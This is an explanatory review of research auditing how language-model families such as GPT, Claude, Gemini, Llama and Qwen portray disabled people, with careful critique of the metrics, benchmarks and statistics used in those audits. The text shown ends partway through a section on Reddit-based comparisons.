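# How portrayals of disabled people differ between AI model families, and what cross-model audits can show

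## Disability stereotypes, model families and the idea of a cross-model audit

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to a written request, called a prompt. The best-known commercial examples are OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. People use them to write stories, sift job applications and describe photographs, and any of these tasks may involve a disabled person. Researchers have repeatedly found that the models then write in a patronising, pitying or admiring way. It is less clear whether every company's models do this to the same extent and in the same way. A cross-model audit addresses this question by giving several models the same prompts, scoring their replies and comparing the scores.

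### Ableism and the models of disability

Ableism is prejudice or discrimination that treats non-disabled bodies and minds as the norm and disabled people as lesser. It need not be hostile. *How adults with cerebral palsy successfully confront and cope with ableism*, a peer-led research project, describes forms ranging from pity, paternalistic protection and unwarranted praise to avoidance, hate speech and violence. Paternalistic behaviour can turn hostile, as when a stranger offers help, is refused and gets angry. People with cerebral palsy also face more negative attitudes than people with some other impairments, such as amputations or sensory impairments.

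Whether a sentence counts as ableist depends partly on how one understands disability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability* entry sets out the two main views. The medical model attributes the limits on a disabled person's life mainly to the body or mind itself. The social model attributes them to how society treats people with impairments, whether by deliberately excluding them or by designing buildings and routines without considering them. If steps keep a wheelchair user out of a library, the medical model would explain this mainly by her impairment, while the social model would point to the steps. Few people defend the medical model outright, but doctors and philosophers often adopt it without meaning to. The social model now dominates in law and social science, though critics argue that its stronger versions understate the effects of impairment itself. A third view,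 the affirmative model, questions whether disability is mainly a disadvantage.

An auditor has to take a position in this dispute. *ABLEIST* (Phutane, Jung and colleagues, 2025) audited six models on simulated hiring conversations and counted "technoableism", the framing of technology as a way to fix or overcome a disability, among the faults. Its example, from GPT-4.1, is "with the right tools, they can be just as productive as anyone else." Many readers would find that generous. Offering a screen reader is consistent even with the social model, which calls for removing barriers. The objection is that the sentence makes the candidate's competence conditional on the equipment. Whoever scores the text has to make the fine distinction between offering equipment and treating competence as dependent on it.

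### The main stereotypes

The example sentences below all concern an invented character, Maya, a blind accountant of 34.

| Stereotype | What the text does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | Shows the person as helpless, passive or reliant on others | "Maya relies on her sister for everything." |
| Infantilisation | Treats an adult as childlike, incapable or in need of supervision | "Maya was so proud of ordering her own coffee." |
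| Inspiration porn | Admires the person merely for living with a disability | "If Maya can get to work every day, what's our excuse?" |
| Superhuman talent | Credits the disability with extraordinary gifts | "Because she is blind, Maya never misses an error." |
| Tokenism | Values the person for meeting a diversity goal | "Hiring Maya would do wonders for our diversity figures." |

Stereotypes of dependence and infantilisation overlap. *Mapping Ableism* links stories that show disabled people as helpless and passive with paternalistic treatment by non-disabled people. In *The experience of cerebral palsy stigma amongst adults living in the UK*, one wheelchair user recalls strangers patting her hand and talking to her as if to a baby. Phutane and colleagues use one label, "infantilization", for both. It covers any passage that questions a candidate's competence, independence or autonomy because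 of disability, so asking how a disabled teacher would monitor a class counts even if nobody treats the teacher as a child. A high rate of "infantilization" may therefore reflect only doubts about competence.

Besides technoableism, they use three other labels. One-size-fits-all ableism is the assumption that everyone with a given disability is alike. Anticipated ableism means raising the worry that parents or clients will object to a disabled employee, and ability saviorism means offering a disabled person help they have shown no need for.

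Several of these portrayals are flattering. The best-known criticism of such portrayals comes from the Australian disability activist Stella Young, in her 2014 talk *I'm not your inspiration, thank you very much*. When Young was 15, a neighbour wanted to nominate her for a community achievement award, and her parents pointed out that she had not achieved anything. She went to school, had an after-school job and watched television. Young argues that such admiration uses disabled people for the benefit of others, who come away feeling that their own lives could be worse. It also rests on low expectations, because it treats ordinary acts such as getting out of bed as remarkable.

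*'Disabled joy is resistance'* recounts findings from social psychology that non-disabled people tend to see disabled people as warm but incompetent. Most of those studies concerned wheelchair users, so the finding may not apply to every impairment. Models can show the same pattern. *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations* (2026) describes an earlier test in which ChatGPT compared two résumés that differed only in their disability-related content. It often added excessive praise to the résumé that mentioned disability while subtly playing down the candidate's experience, so a count of kind words would have scored the response as favourable treatment.

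### "Disabled person" or "person with a disability"

Disabled people disagree about what to be called. Person-first wording ("a person with autism") names the person before the diagnosis, while identity-first wording ("an autistic person") treats disability as part of who someone is. Young deliberately says "disabled people" because the social model holds that society disables people. Sharif, McCall and Bolante (2022), in *Should I Say "Disabled People" or "People with Disabilities"?*, surveyed 519 disabled people in 23 countries. Overall, 49% preferred identity-first wording, 33% preferred person-first and 18% had no preference. Among people with mobility disabilities, more preferred person-first (46%) than identity-first (39%).

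Even among people with the same diagnosis, studies can find opposite preferences. *Social media shaping autism perception and identity* cites one study in which 87% of autistic adults preferred identity-first wording and a Dutch study in which 68% preferred person-first. People may also use one form for themselves and another for others. In *Person-first and identity-first disability language* (2024), a survey with 875 valid responses, 42% of participants mostly used identity-first wording about themselves, but 27% did so about others. *The relationship between disability identity and use of person-first and identity-first language* (Janiszewski, Friedel and colleagues, 2025) found that people with a stronger disability identity were more likely to choose identity-first wording.

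An audit's scorer should not mark either person-first or identity-first language as an error, or the audit will partly measure which style guide a model follows. The auditor also has to choose one form for the prompts, and that choice could affect the replies. Spilfogel, Teunissen and Kamenetsky (2026), in *Person-First or Identity-First*, found that the choice made no difference to how central to someone's identity a disability seemed to 238 young adults, most of them not disabled. This is mildly reassuring about human readers, but language models may react differently.

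### Model families and how developers build them

A model family is the set of models that one developer releases under one name, such as GPT or Claude, across sizes and years. A version is one released model, such as GPT-4.1 or Claude 3.7. Auditors test versions, and developers replace these quickly, so a result from Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 is evidence about that version and only indirectly about the Gemini family.

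Developers first train a model version to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text, much of it from the web. This gives the model its knowledge and many associations, including associations with disability. In post-training, they train it further on chosen examples and on ratings of its answers, which shapes its tone, refusals and values. The company that runs the model usually adds a system prompt, a standing set of instructions that precedes whatever the user types. An auditor who uses the developer's programming interface may bypass the public chat application's system prompt, and so may see different behaviour from what the public sees.

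The last ingredient is chance. At each step the model assigns a score z to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random with probability

p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T is the sampling temperature. Say that after "Maya was" the only candidates are "brave", with probability 0.8 at T = 1, and "late", with 0.2. At T = 0.5 the odds go from 4:1 to 16:1, and "brave" comes up about 94% of the time. As T approaches zero the software always takes the likelier word. Auditors have made different choices here. Phutane and colleagues set the temperature to 0.7 and generated five conversations for each combination of candidate, occupation and model. Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher (2026), in *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles*, used 1.0 and ran each disability prompt ten times, because the replies vary. Setting every model to the same temperature does not make them equally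 variable, either, since one model may spread its probabilities more widely than another to begin with.

This account leads to two opposite expectations about model families. All the large developers train on much the same web text, so if pity and admiration for disabled people are common there, every family should pick them up and portray disabled people similarly. But each developer does its own post-training. Bombieri and colleagues note that almost all recent models come with built-in de-biasing and guards that can block a question or alter an answer, and that companies rarely disclose how these work. If post-training determines the portrayal, the families should differ, most visibly in tone and in how often they refuse.

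Moharana, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Accessibility People, You Go Work on That Thing of Yours over There*, interviewed 25 AI practitioners at a large technology firm. One research engineer called inspiration porn an overwhelming problem in the firm's language models and suspected that it came from their strong baseline positivity, which was a deliberate design choice. The same engineer had traced an early model's surplus of people with cerebral palsy and people in wheelchairs to specific training data. This is one person's account, and the part about positivity is a hypothesis. Still, it shows why similar portrayals across model families would not prove that web data is to blame, or different ones that post-training is. If every developer trains for a cheerful, agreeable tone, post-training will make the families more alike, and if one developer's data contains an odd batch, the data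 will set that family apart.

### Paired prompts and the disability effect

Young's test for her award was whether anything she did would count as an achievement "if you took disability out of the equation". Auditors apply the same basic method to models with paired prompts, which are identical except that one mentions a disability. To produce many pairs, they write a template with a slot for the disability and reuse it across conditions and models. Bombieri and colleagues asked models to imagine being a certain person and to write a social media post introducing themselves and doing one other activity, such as sharing the day's emotions. They combined six ways of filling the person slot (a person with a disability, with autism, with blindness and so on) with six activities to make 36 disability prompts. The neutral prompts used only "a person".

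Prompts that differ only in whether they mention a disability are hard to write. One of the six activities was to share experiences related to "your disability", which makes no sense for the neutral character, so Bombieri and colleagues used "your status" instead. Panda, Yadav and Malviya (2026), in *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models*, tested models that describe images. They used a neutral prompt to request a description of the person in the picture, and a second prompt to request the same description "considering they may have" a given condition. In their example, the neutral description is of a person working at a desk in a tidy office. When the prompt mentions mental health disorders, the description is of someone withdrawn and tense who may be struggling inside, which nothing in the picture supports. But the second prompt is also an instruction to take the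 condition into account, so some of the change may come from the model following it.

Once the replies have scores, the disability effect for one model and one template is a subtraction:

disability effect = average score with the disability prompt − average score with the neutral prompt

The subtraction matters because models differ in style regardless of whom they are writing about. For example, one model's stories might score 0.9 for positive tone with a disabled character and 0.7 without, while another's score 0.6 and 0.4. The first model writes more positively overall, but the disability effect is 0.2 in both. Panda and colleagues instead summarize their word-based scores by the share of pairs in which the score drops by at least 5% of its neutral value. This measures how often replies get worse, but not by how much. Because it counts only drops, it also misses replies that become gushing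 when the score measures positive tone.

### Three automatic scores

VADER is a sentiment tool that looks up the emotional charge of each word in a list, adjusts for things such as negation and emphasis, and returns a score between −1 and +1. Bombieri and colleagues count a post as positive above 0.05 and negative below −0.05. Because VADER rates words and cannot detect stereotypes, it gives inspiration porn very positive scores.

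Regard is a classifier, a small model that sorts texts into categories, in this case by whether they lead a reader to think well or badly of the person described. This differs from sentiment, because a text can sound positive and still lower someone's standing. For example, "Maya cheerfully accepts that she will never manage a team" contains a happy word but makes Maya seem less capable.

An LLM judge is a language model that scores the output of other models. The auditor gives it definitions and the text, and it returns labels, such as whether tokenism is present. An LLM judge can detect stereotypes that no word list contains, but it also makes errors, and its labels depend on its training. Phutane and colleagues compared candidate judges' labels with expert labels and chose a version of GPT-5, which is from the same family as one of the six models they audited.

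### Two models and one prompt

One story from each of two models is not enough to show that they portray disabled people differently. If models A and B are each asked for a short story about a blind woman's first day in a new job, A might have a colleague lead her by the arm to her desk and show her how to use the kettle, while B might have her find a fault in the accounts before lunch, to applause from the office. The first story seems to infantilise her and the second to give her superhuman talent, but both are random draws, and a second run might give the opposite result. A may also write every newcomer as timid, sighted or not, which would only show up in a comparison with a neutral prompt that doesn't mention blindness.

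Repeated runs and a neutral pair address those two doubts, but the result may still depend on the template. Suppose the auditor collects hundreds of stories and finds that mentioning blindness raises the share with infantilising passages by 30 percentage points in model A and by 10 in model B. That difference is real for this template. The auditor then tries another template, in which the blind woman chairs a meeting, and the increases are 5 points in A and 25 in B. Averaged over the two templates, the effect is 17.5 points for both models, but an auditor who used only the first would have concluded that A is more ableist.

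## Fixed questions put to many models

To avoid depending on one template, an auditor can write hundreds and put them to every model. *AccessEval* (Panda, Agarwal and Patel, 2025) did this with 21 models. Its questions ask for practical advice in six domains: education, finance, healthcare, hospitality, media and technology. The team used GPT-4o to generate typical users for each domain, such as a doctor or a patient, then generated questions for each user and filtered them by hand. This left 234 neutral questions. Each also has a version with a slot for a disability category, and filling the slot with each of nine categories gives 2,106 disability questions.

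Some pairs of questions match closely, as when "How do I plan for an emergency fund?" becomes the same question "as a person with Speech Impairments". Others match less well. For example, "How can AI improve diagnostics?" becomes a question about detecting conditions in patients with mental health and behavioural disorders, which is narrower and probably harder to answer, no matter who asks it.

The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two from Cohere and 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. None was a Gemini model. All ran at a temperature of 0.1 with a one-line system prompt telling them to be a helpful assistant.

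### The degradation rate

Panda and colleagues scored every answer with VADER, Regard and an LLM judge, Qwen2.5-72B, which rated relevance, completeness, accuracy and clarity on a ten-point scale. For each score M they then calculated how often the disability answer was worse than its neutral twin:

degradation rate = (1/N) × Σ 1[ M(neutral) − M(disability) ≥ 0.05 × M(neutral) ]

The sum runs over all N pairs, and the bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In the paper's text, the team calls the threshold "5 percentage points", but in the formula it is 5% of the neutral score. They used Regard to measure how negatively a text presents someone, so a higher score is worse, and they must have reversed the sign for it. Panda, Yadav and Malviya later used the same kind of rate for image descriptions.

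| Model | Regard (%) | VADER (%) | LLM judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.31 | 51.37 | 48.78 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56.36 | 59.33 | 29.15 |
| Cohere Command A | 56.14 | 57.31 | 54.01 |
| Cohere Command R+ | 58.19 | 55.24 | 40.02 |
| Phi-4 | 61.34 | 50.04 | 41.45 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 55.03 | 55.55 | 22.83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.60 | 51.09 | 34.04 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 52.08 | 58.02 | 56.83 |

Whether GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranks worse depends on which measure an audit uses. They differ by one point on Regard. Claude is worse by 8 points on VADER, but GPT-4o is worse by almost 20 points on the judge's ratings.

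The table also gives little evidence that models in the same family have similar rates. Cohere's two models are 14 points apart on the judge's ratings, Microsoft's two Phi models are 19 apart, and the six Qwen models range from 31% to 57%. These gaps are about as large as the one between GPT-4o and Claude. A low rate also does not necessarily mean that a model answers well about disability. Phi-3.5-mini, a small model, has the lowest judge rate of all 21, which could mean that its disability answers are good or that its neutral answers were mediocre to begin with.

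### What chance alone would produce

Suppose that mentioning a disability made no difference at all. The two answers in a pair would still differ, because they answer differently worded questions and because of sampling, and each would be equally likely to have the higher score. Let s be the share of pairs whose scores are tied or too close to pass the 5% threshold. The rest split evenly, so

noise floor ≈ (1 − s) / 2

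The floor is 45% if a tenth of the pairs are too close to count, and 35% if three tenths are. Regard gives finely graded scores, so such pairs should be fairly rare and the floor should be somewhat under 50%.

All 21 models have Regard rates between 46.6% and 61.3%. GPT-4o's 57% is therefore perhaps ten points above what an audit would report if disability had no effect. If the differences between paired scores follow a bell curve, a rate of 57% corresponds to a small average shift, about a fifth of a standard deviation. The percentage is easy to misread as a large effect. Panda and colleagues make this mistake when they describe answers about hearing impairments as "over 67% more negative in sentiment". The figure means that 67% of those pairs had a lower VADER score, when chance would give less than 50%. For mental and behavioural disorders the VADER rate was 44%, which may reflect no effect.

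The judge's ratings need a different floor. The sample ratings are all whole numbers, and the average ratings published for two of the models are mostly between 7 and 8, so many pairs must tie. If half of them do, the floor is 25%, and Claude's 29% is only just above it. The 5% threshold also has no effect on whole-number ratings, since a drop of one point from 8 is already 12.5%. Thresholds of 1%, 5% and 10% should therefore all give the same share of cases with a drop, but the paper's own check reports 85%, 58% and 30% for Llama-3.1-8B. The main results give 45% for the same model at the 5% threshold.

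A relative threshold has another weakness, which appears when scores are close to zero. The condition in the formula is the same as M(disability) ≤ 0.95 × M(neutral). Here is what it does at different neutral scores:

| Neutral score | Disability answer counts as degraded at or below | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.855 | A drop of 0.045 is needed |
| 0.02 | 0.019 | A drop of 0.001 is enough |
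| 0 | 0 | Two identical scores count as degradation |
| −0.40 | −0.38 | A slight improvement, to −0.39, counts as degradation |

VADER's overall score can be negative, so all four cases can occur, and the last two raise the noise floor. Panda and colleagues describe their VADER metric only as a polarity score on which higher is better. If they used VADER's separate measure of how much of a text is positive, which cannot be negative, the last row no longer applies, but the others still do.

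### What the significance tests add

The paper also uses paired t-tests to check whether the average score differs between neutral and disability answers. The statistic t is the average difference divided by its standard error. For the judge's ratings, t is 34.1 for GPT-4o, 7.5 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 2.4 for Phi-3.5-mini, and the difference is significant at the usual p < 0.05 threshold for all 21 models. Panda and colleagues also report significant drops on VADER and Regard for every model, but give figures only for Llama-3.1-8B, where the t-values had magnitudes of 8.9 and 4.3. The paper's analysis of variance adds no information, because with two groups its F statistic equals t squared.

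The tests make it unlikely that the effects are due to chance alone, but the effects could still be small. With 2,106 pairs, an average drop of only one twentieth of a standard deviation gives a t of 2.3.

The pairs are also less independent than the tests require, because each neutral answer appears in nine of them. In the worst case, where those nine pairs are perfectly correlated, there are only 234 independent comparisons and every t-statistic falls to a third of its value. GPT-4o's would still be above 11 and Claude's would be 2.5, but Phi-3.5-mini's would be only 0.8. On the same assumption, the judge's 20-point gap between GPT-4o and Claude would still be more than four standard errors, while the 8-point VADER gap would be less than two.

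A more serious problem with the judge's ratings is that Panda and colleagues gave the judge different instructions for neutral and disability answers. They told it to review neutral answers as an expert in inclusive design and general user experience. For disability answers, they told it to act as an expert in accessibility and assistive technology and look for advice that lacked disability-specific accommodations. The sample reviews in the instructions also differed, with a score of 8 out of 10 for neutral answers and 7 out of 10 for disability answers. This stricter marking could explain some or all of the average drop.

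This affects the comparison between models less, because every model was scored with the same two marking schemes. Claude's judge rate is lower than GPT-4o's for all nine disabilities and in all six domains, where the gap ranges from 7 points in technology to 33 in finance. The VADER result is less consistent. Claude is worse in five domains but better in healthcare, where 51% of its pairs degraded, compared with 60% of GPT-4o's. The captions of the paper's two tables by domain for Regard and VADER seem to be swapped, so these figures use the labelling that matches the overall averages. The best-supported difference in AccessEval is that mentioning a disability lowered the rated quality of GPT-4o's advice more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

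That finding is about advice, which can get worse without involving a stereotype. When Panda and colleagues read Llama-3.1-8B's answers, the errors they found were mostly mix-ups. The model recommended captions and sign-language interpreters for film-makers with vision impairments, and screen readers for people with hearing impairments. Asked about credit cards for people with mental health disorders, it made up a "mental health program" for one card after another. These answers would serve a disabled user badly, but it is hard to call them pitying or infantilising. It looks more as if the model failed to distinguish between disabilities.

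### Guessing who is asking

*Who's Asking?* (Hari, Panda and colleagues, 2025) reused the AccessEval questions to look for stereotypes more directly. Eight open-weight models were given one question at a time and told to infer the writer's gender, income, education, cultural background and location, choosing one of two labels for each. A question about starting a podcast reveals none of these things, so a careful model would decline to choose. But the instructions had no "cannot tell" option, so a model could decline only by breaking the required format.

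The models differed widely in how often they guessed. Phi-4-mini gave a definite answer to 15% of neutral questions and 13% of disability questions, while Qwen2.5-72B did so for 94% and 97%. Mentioning a disability hardly changed these rates, except in Llama 3.3 70B, where it raised the rate by 12 points. Size mattered more, with the two largest models answering 82% of neutral questions on average and the three smallest answering 49%.

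Disability had more influence on what the models guessed:

- **Gender.** Llama 3.1 8B guessed "male" for 83% of neutral questions, but for 64% of those about learning disorders. With sensory and cognitive disorders, the share of "male" guesses was 15% in Llama 3.3 70B and 6% in Llama 3.2 3B.
- **Income.** All three Qwen models guessed "low income" for under 5% of neutral questions. With genetic and developmental disorders Qwen2.5-3B did so for 20%, and with learning disorders Qwen2.5-72B did so for 18%. Llama 3.2 3B guessed "low income" for 93% of mobility questions and for every question about genetic disorders.

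Qwen2.5-3B guessed "male" every time, whether or not the question mentioned a disability, so its disability effect is zero despite an extreme gender bias. Qwen2.5-72B, from the same family and generation, guessed "male" less than 10% of the time. A claim about "Qwen" based on only one of these models would have been badly wrong about the other.

There are two reasons for caution about the gender shifts. First, the percentages count only the questions that a model answered, and Llama 3.2 3B declined most of the gender ones, so its 6% is based on a minority that may not be representative. Second, the person asking a question about disability is often not the disabled person. When someone asks how parents can support children with vision impairments at home, a guess of "female" may reflect a stereotype about carers, such as parents and teachers, more than one about disabled people. The income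 guesses have the same ambiguity, although a stereotype about carers seems less likely to explain why a model would guess that someone is poor.

### Which disabilities the advice mentions

An auditor can also ask about disability in general, without naming a type, and see which types the model mentions. In *Who Gets Left Behind?*, Dash, Bangera and colleagues (2025) asked 17 models 35 general questions, such as how workplaces can become more accessible to people with disabilities. They measured each answer's coverage, the share of AccessEval's nine disability categories that it addresses. An answer that addresses mobility, hearing and mental health has a coverage of 3/9, or 0.33.

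| Model | All nine categories | Vision | Speech | Genetic and developmental | Mental health |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.638 | 0.914 | 0.257 | 0.400 | 0.514 |
| Cohere Command R | 0.622 | 0.943 | 0.114 | 0.286 | 0.600 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.616 | 0.829 | 0.200 | 0.429 | 0.543 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.590 | 0.743 | 0.257 | 0.429 | 0.629 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.435 | 0.743 | 0.257 | 0.143 | 0.229 |

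The first column of figures is the average across all nine categories, and each of the others gives the share of the 35 answers that dealt with one category. GPT-4.1 had the highest average, equivalent to 5.7 categories per answer, and Qwen2.5-1.5B had the lowest, equivalent to 3.9. Every model covered vision and mobility far more often than speech or developmental disabilities, and none covered speech in more than 34% of its answers.

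The level of detail was even more uneven. GPT-4.1 gave several concrete details about vision in 34% of its answers, whereas none of the 17 models did so for genetic and developmental disorders. Some of this imbalance may come from the questions. A question about public spaces naturally brings up ramps, and a good answer may not need a paragraph on dyslexia. But an answer about workplaces that omits speech and mental health leaves out many people.

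The differences between the commercial models are slight. Claude 3.5 Haiku mentioned vision less often than GPT-4.1 and mental health more often, but the mental health gap is 4 answers out of 35, which could easily be luck. GPT-4.1 also had an advantage over the other models because it drafted the questions and judged the answers. A second judge from the Qwen family agreed with it reasonably well (a kappa of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), but the questions may still have suited GPT-4.1.

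Changing the prompt had about as much effect as changing the model. Dash and colleagues gave four of the smaller models an instruction that listed all nine categories and asked for practical advice on each where relevant. Coverage rose by 0.03 to 0.05, compared with a gap of 0.05 between GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. I am surprised that the instruction achieved so little. Even with the full list, the four models covered at most 61% of it. The limit of 512 tokens per answer may be part of the reason, because it would cut off long answers.

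### BBQ and its disability questions

The most widely used fixed questions come from *BBQ* (2021), a hand-built multiple-choice set by Parrish and colleagues that covers 11 categories, including disability status. Each item describes two people, and the model must choose which of them fits a stereotype or answer that it cannot tell. An item might describe Maya, a blind accountant, and Ruth, who is sighted, both handing in their accounts, followed by the question of who made the mistakes. This version is ambiguous, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. The disambiguated version adds that Ruth's accounts contained three errors and Maya's none. The right answer is then Ruth, and a model that still picks Maya is following a stereotype over the facts. Each item also has a reversed question (who made no mistakes?), so that a model does not look biased merely because it tends to pick the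 first name.

The usual bias score for ambiguous questions is

bias = (1 − accuracy) × (2b − 1)

where b is the share of stereotyped choices among the answers that name a person. Say a model answers "cannot tell" 95% of the time and picks the stereotyped person in four fifths of the remaining cases. Its bias score is 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03, on a scale from −1 to 1. The score is almost zero even though the model's guesses, when it makes them, lean heavily one way. Training a model to be cautious with questions that look like bias tests is thus enough to do well on the ambiguous half of BBQ.

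Recent models do very well on *BBQ*. Stanford's AIMS page for the benchmark, which draws on results for 81 models and 999 items, marks it as saturated, meaning that scores are now too high to tell the models apart. If the 999 items were split equally among the 11 categories, about 90 would be on disability, and two wrong answers would change a model's disability accuracy by about two percentage points.

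An overall BBQ score in a system card, the safety report that a developer publishes with a new model, gives very little information about disability. If all categories counted equally, a model could lose 22 points of accuracy on the disability items and its overall accuracy would fall by only 2. Comparing GPT, Gemini and Claude on disability requires each model's score for that category alone, under the same prompt and the same rules for counting refusals.

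### Stigma towards mental illness

Sociologists have measured stigma with fixed questions for decades, and some auditors have given the same questionnaires to language models. Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025), in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, used a questionnaire from a long-running US survey. Each of its vignettes briefly describes an invented person who has symptoms of depression, schizophrenia or alcohol dependence or, in the control version, only ordinary worries. The model then answers questions such as how willing it would be to work closely with this person or have them marry into the family, and how likely the person is to be violent. The team varied the person's gender, race and education to get 72 vignettes, and asked 14 questions about each.

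GPT-4o gave stigmatising answers 38% of the time and Llama 3.1 405B 75% of the time, even though a system prompt told the models how a good therapist behaves. For alcohol dependence alone, the figures were 43% and 79%. No model showed any stigma in the control version. GPT-4o was not significantly better than either of two Llama models with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so its large gap with the 405B model may not reflect a difference between families. Within Llama 3.1, the largest version did worse than the middle one and better than the smallest.

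It is debatable how much of this is prejudice. The vignettes don't mention a diagnosis, and they differ from their controls in far more than that. The man with schizophrenia hears voices that tell him what to do and has stopped washing and eating regularly. Reluctance to share an office with him may be a response to this crisis, but the questionnaire counts it as stigma. However, Llama 3.1 405B almost always rated a person with schizophrenia as likely to be violent towards others, although the vignette gave no reason to think so.

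Sankar, Nafar and colleagues at the online therapy company BetterHelp later tested newer model versions and also examined their reasoning, in *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma* (2026). They gave vignettes on seven conditions and the control to eight models from Anthropic, Meta, DeepSeek and OpenAI, and asked each model to reason in writing before it answered. They then used an LLM judge, whose labels they had checked against those of clinicians, to search the reasoning for stigmatising passages.

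The models' reasoning contained much more stigma than their answers. One model accepted a woman with depression marrying into the family because depression is treatable, which implies that an incurable condition would be a reason to refuse. The more capable Claude models gave better answers than the others, but their reasoning was not better to the same degree. Asking for reasoning also made the final answers less stigmatising, so two audits of the same model can produce different results just because only one asked for reasoning first. Telling the models to act as a therapist improved answers but made the reasoning worse in most models.

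Across the 42 prompts about ordinary worries, the judge found 18 stigmatising passages in Claude Opus 4.5's reasoning, compared with 40 to 58 for the three other models that Sankar and colleagues discuss in detail. But Claude Opus 4.5 was also the judge. A rerun with a judge from another model family would show whether the difference holds.

Otherwise the models resembled each other. Eating disorders, bipolar disorder and schizophrenia attracted the most stigma in nearly all of them, and Sankar and colleagues suspect that the models share biases from their training data. The scoring could equally explain this pattern. The most common fault in the eating disorder vignettes was treating normal behaviour as a symptom. One example is the phrase "shows signs of an eating disorder", which a model generated about a man in a vignette that the clinicians had written to depict an eating disorder. If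 recognising the condition counts as stigma, every competent model will have a high count for it, whatever biases its training data contained.

Neither of these studies includes Gemini, and neither do AccessEval and its two successors. The preprint *Bias in Large Language Models for Mental Health* does include it among nine models that answered ten social questions about vignettes. However, its metrics compare the models' wording with that of human experts, and a reply can be worded quite differently from an expert's without being more stigmatising.

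### What the format leaves out

Fixed questions are quick to ask and easy to match across models. An auditor can put the same 2,106 prompts to a new version on the day of its release and compare its answers with the previous version's. With multiple-choice questions, there is no prose to score. No other kind of study in this field offers as many comparisons per model, and small effects such as the Regard shift in AccessEval could not be detected without them.

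Answers to fixed questions rarely include people, which limits the stereotypes they can reveal. A guide to saving money with a speech impairment has no character for the model to infantilise or admire, and an answer that is just a letter from A to E has no tone. Most of the stereotypes that disabled people complain about need a person, a scene and some freedom in the writing. Models have also had plenty of practice with direct questions about prejudice. SafetyNews reports that the team of Xi Wang, a cognitive scientist at Peking University, asked Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek to rate statements such as "mental illness is caused by a lack of self-discipline." The models' ratings were generally less stigmatising than those of thousands of people in earlier surveys. Wang said that stigma "often does not appear in such a direct form", and the team then had the models complete 51 short stories.

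## Stories and self-descriptions written by different models

To write a short story, a model has to set the character's age, who else is in the scene and who makes the decisions. *Identifying Implicit Bias in LLM-based Chat AI Toward People with Intellectual Disabilities* (Coffey, Krahn and colleagues, 2026) used about 25,000 such stories to study how five models portray people with intellectual disabilities.

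The team, from Special Olympics and Oregon State University, chose ordinary situations. Disability Scoop's *AI Has Ideas About Intellectual Disabilities. It's Not Always Accurate* lists crossing a street, playing a sport, going to a store and working at a job. Half the stories were about someone with an intellectual disability and half about someone with no stated diagnosis. GPT-4-Turbo scored all the stories, although it was also one of the five models tested.

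The main findings of Special Olympics' *Is AI Fair?* (2026) held for all five models, according to the organisation's press release. The models portrayed people with intellectual disabilities as childlike, had others supervise them and make their decisions, and presented them as inspiring for doing everyday tasks. Other characters hesitated more about including them. The models also tended to make them younger, even when the prompt didn't indicate an age.

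The press release adds that stories were in some cases "over 100 times more likely to have a paternalistic tone". It doesn't give the percentages behind this ratio, which matter because a ratio can be huge when the rate in neutral stories is close to zero. Suppose model A writes paternalistically in 0.4% of neutral stories and 40% of disability stories, and model B in 4% and 64%. The ratio is 100 for A and 16 for B, but the disability effect is about 40 percentage points for A and 60 for B. A reader who saw only the ratios would wrongly conclude that A is the more paternalistic model.

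The effect could also be "consistent across all five models" and still be 5 points in one and 60 in another. If the stories were split evenly, each model wrote 2,500 in each condition, and the standard error of the difference between two shares is at most 1.4 points. Even a 3-point effect would therefore be statistically significant. Neither the press release nor Disability Scoop gives results by model, so their accounts support a claim about the direction of the effect in these five models but not about which family is worse. The large sample also does little to make the results less dependent on the template.

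It is also unclear how many of these stories should include help. An intellectual disability affects learning and everyday skills, so a support worker is sometimes realistic. But Special Olympics says that many people with intellectual disabilities have jobs, own homes and make decisions without a caregiver. The right share is presumably above the neutral rate, but nobody has established how far above. The finding about age avoids this problem because an intellectual disability is lifelong, so a character who has one could be any age. A stated age also leaves a scorer little to interpret.

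In an earlier comparison of two model families, Urbina, Vu and Nguyen (*Disability Ethics and Education in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025) asked ChatGPT-4 and Gemini to describe people, patients and athletes, either with a disability or with no disability status given. Here too, both chatbots gave the disabled people significantly fewer favourable qualities and more limitations, according to Amplitude's *Does ChatGPT Discriminate Against Amputees?* When no status was given, the chatbots mentioned disability in only 3 of 120 descriptions (2.5%), whereas about 15% of people have a disability.

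That comparison is somewhat unfair as a measure of the chatbots, since a short description of a real person might well leave out a bad back or hearing loss. Three mentions are also too few to show that the two chatbots differ. If both were equally likely to mention disability, all three would still come from the same chatbot a quarter of the time.

### Posts in the voice of a disabled person

Some early work found that newer model versions wrote about disability more positively. In *Decoding Ableism in Large Language Models* (2024), Li, Kamaraj and colleagues compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 on prompts that combined disability with gender and social class. They scored the texts with VADER and Regard and reported a marked improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. But they warned that over-idealised portrayals could amount to inspiration porn, which VADER would score as an improvement.

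Bombieri and colleagues examined this possibility by comparing models' posts with those of disabled people. They ran 36 disability prompts ten times each on GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and the open-weight model Mixtral 8x7B, for 360 posts per model. The human posts came from six Reddit forums, one about disability in general and the others about blindness, autism, depression, deafness and cerebral palsy. The researchers used Mixtral to select posts whose writers mentioned their own disability, and three annotators then checked a sample by hand.

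The team scored sentiment with VADER and used a separate classifier to look for signs of depression:

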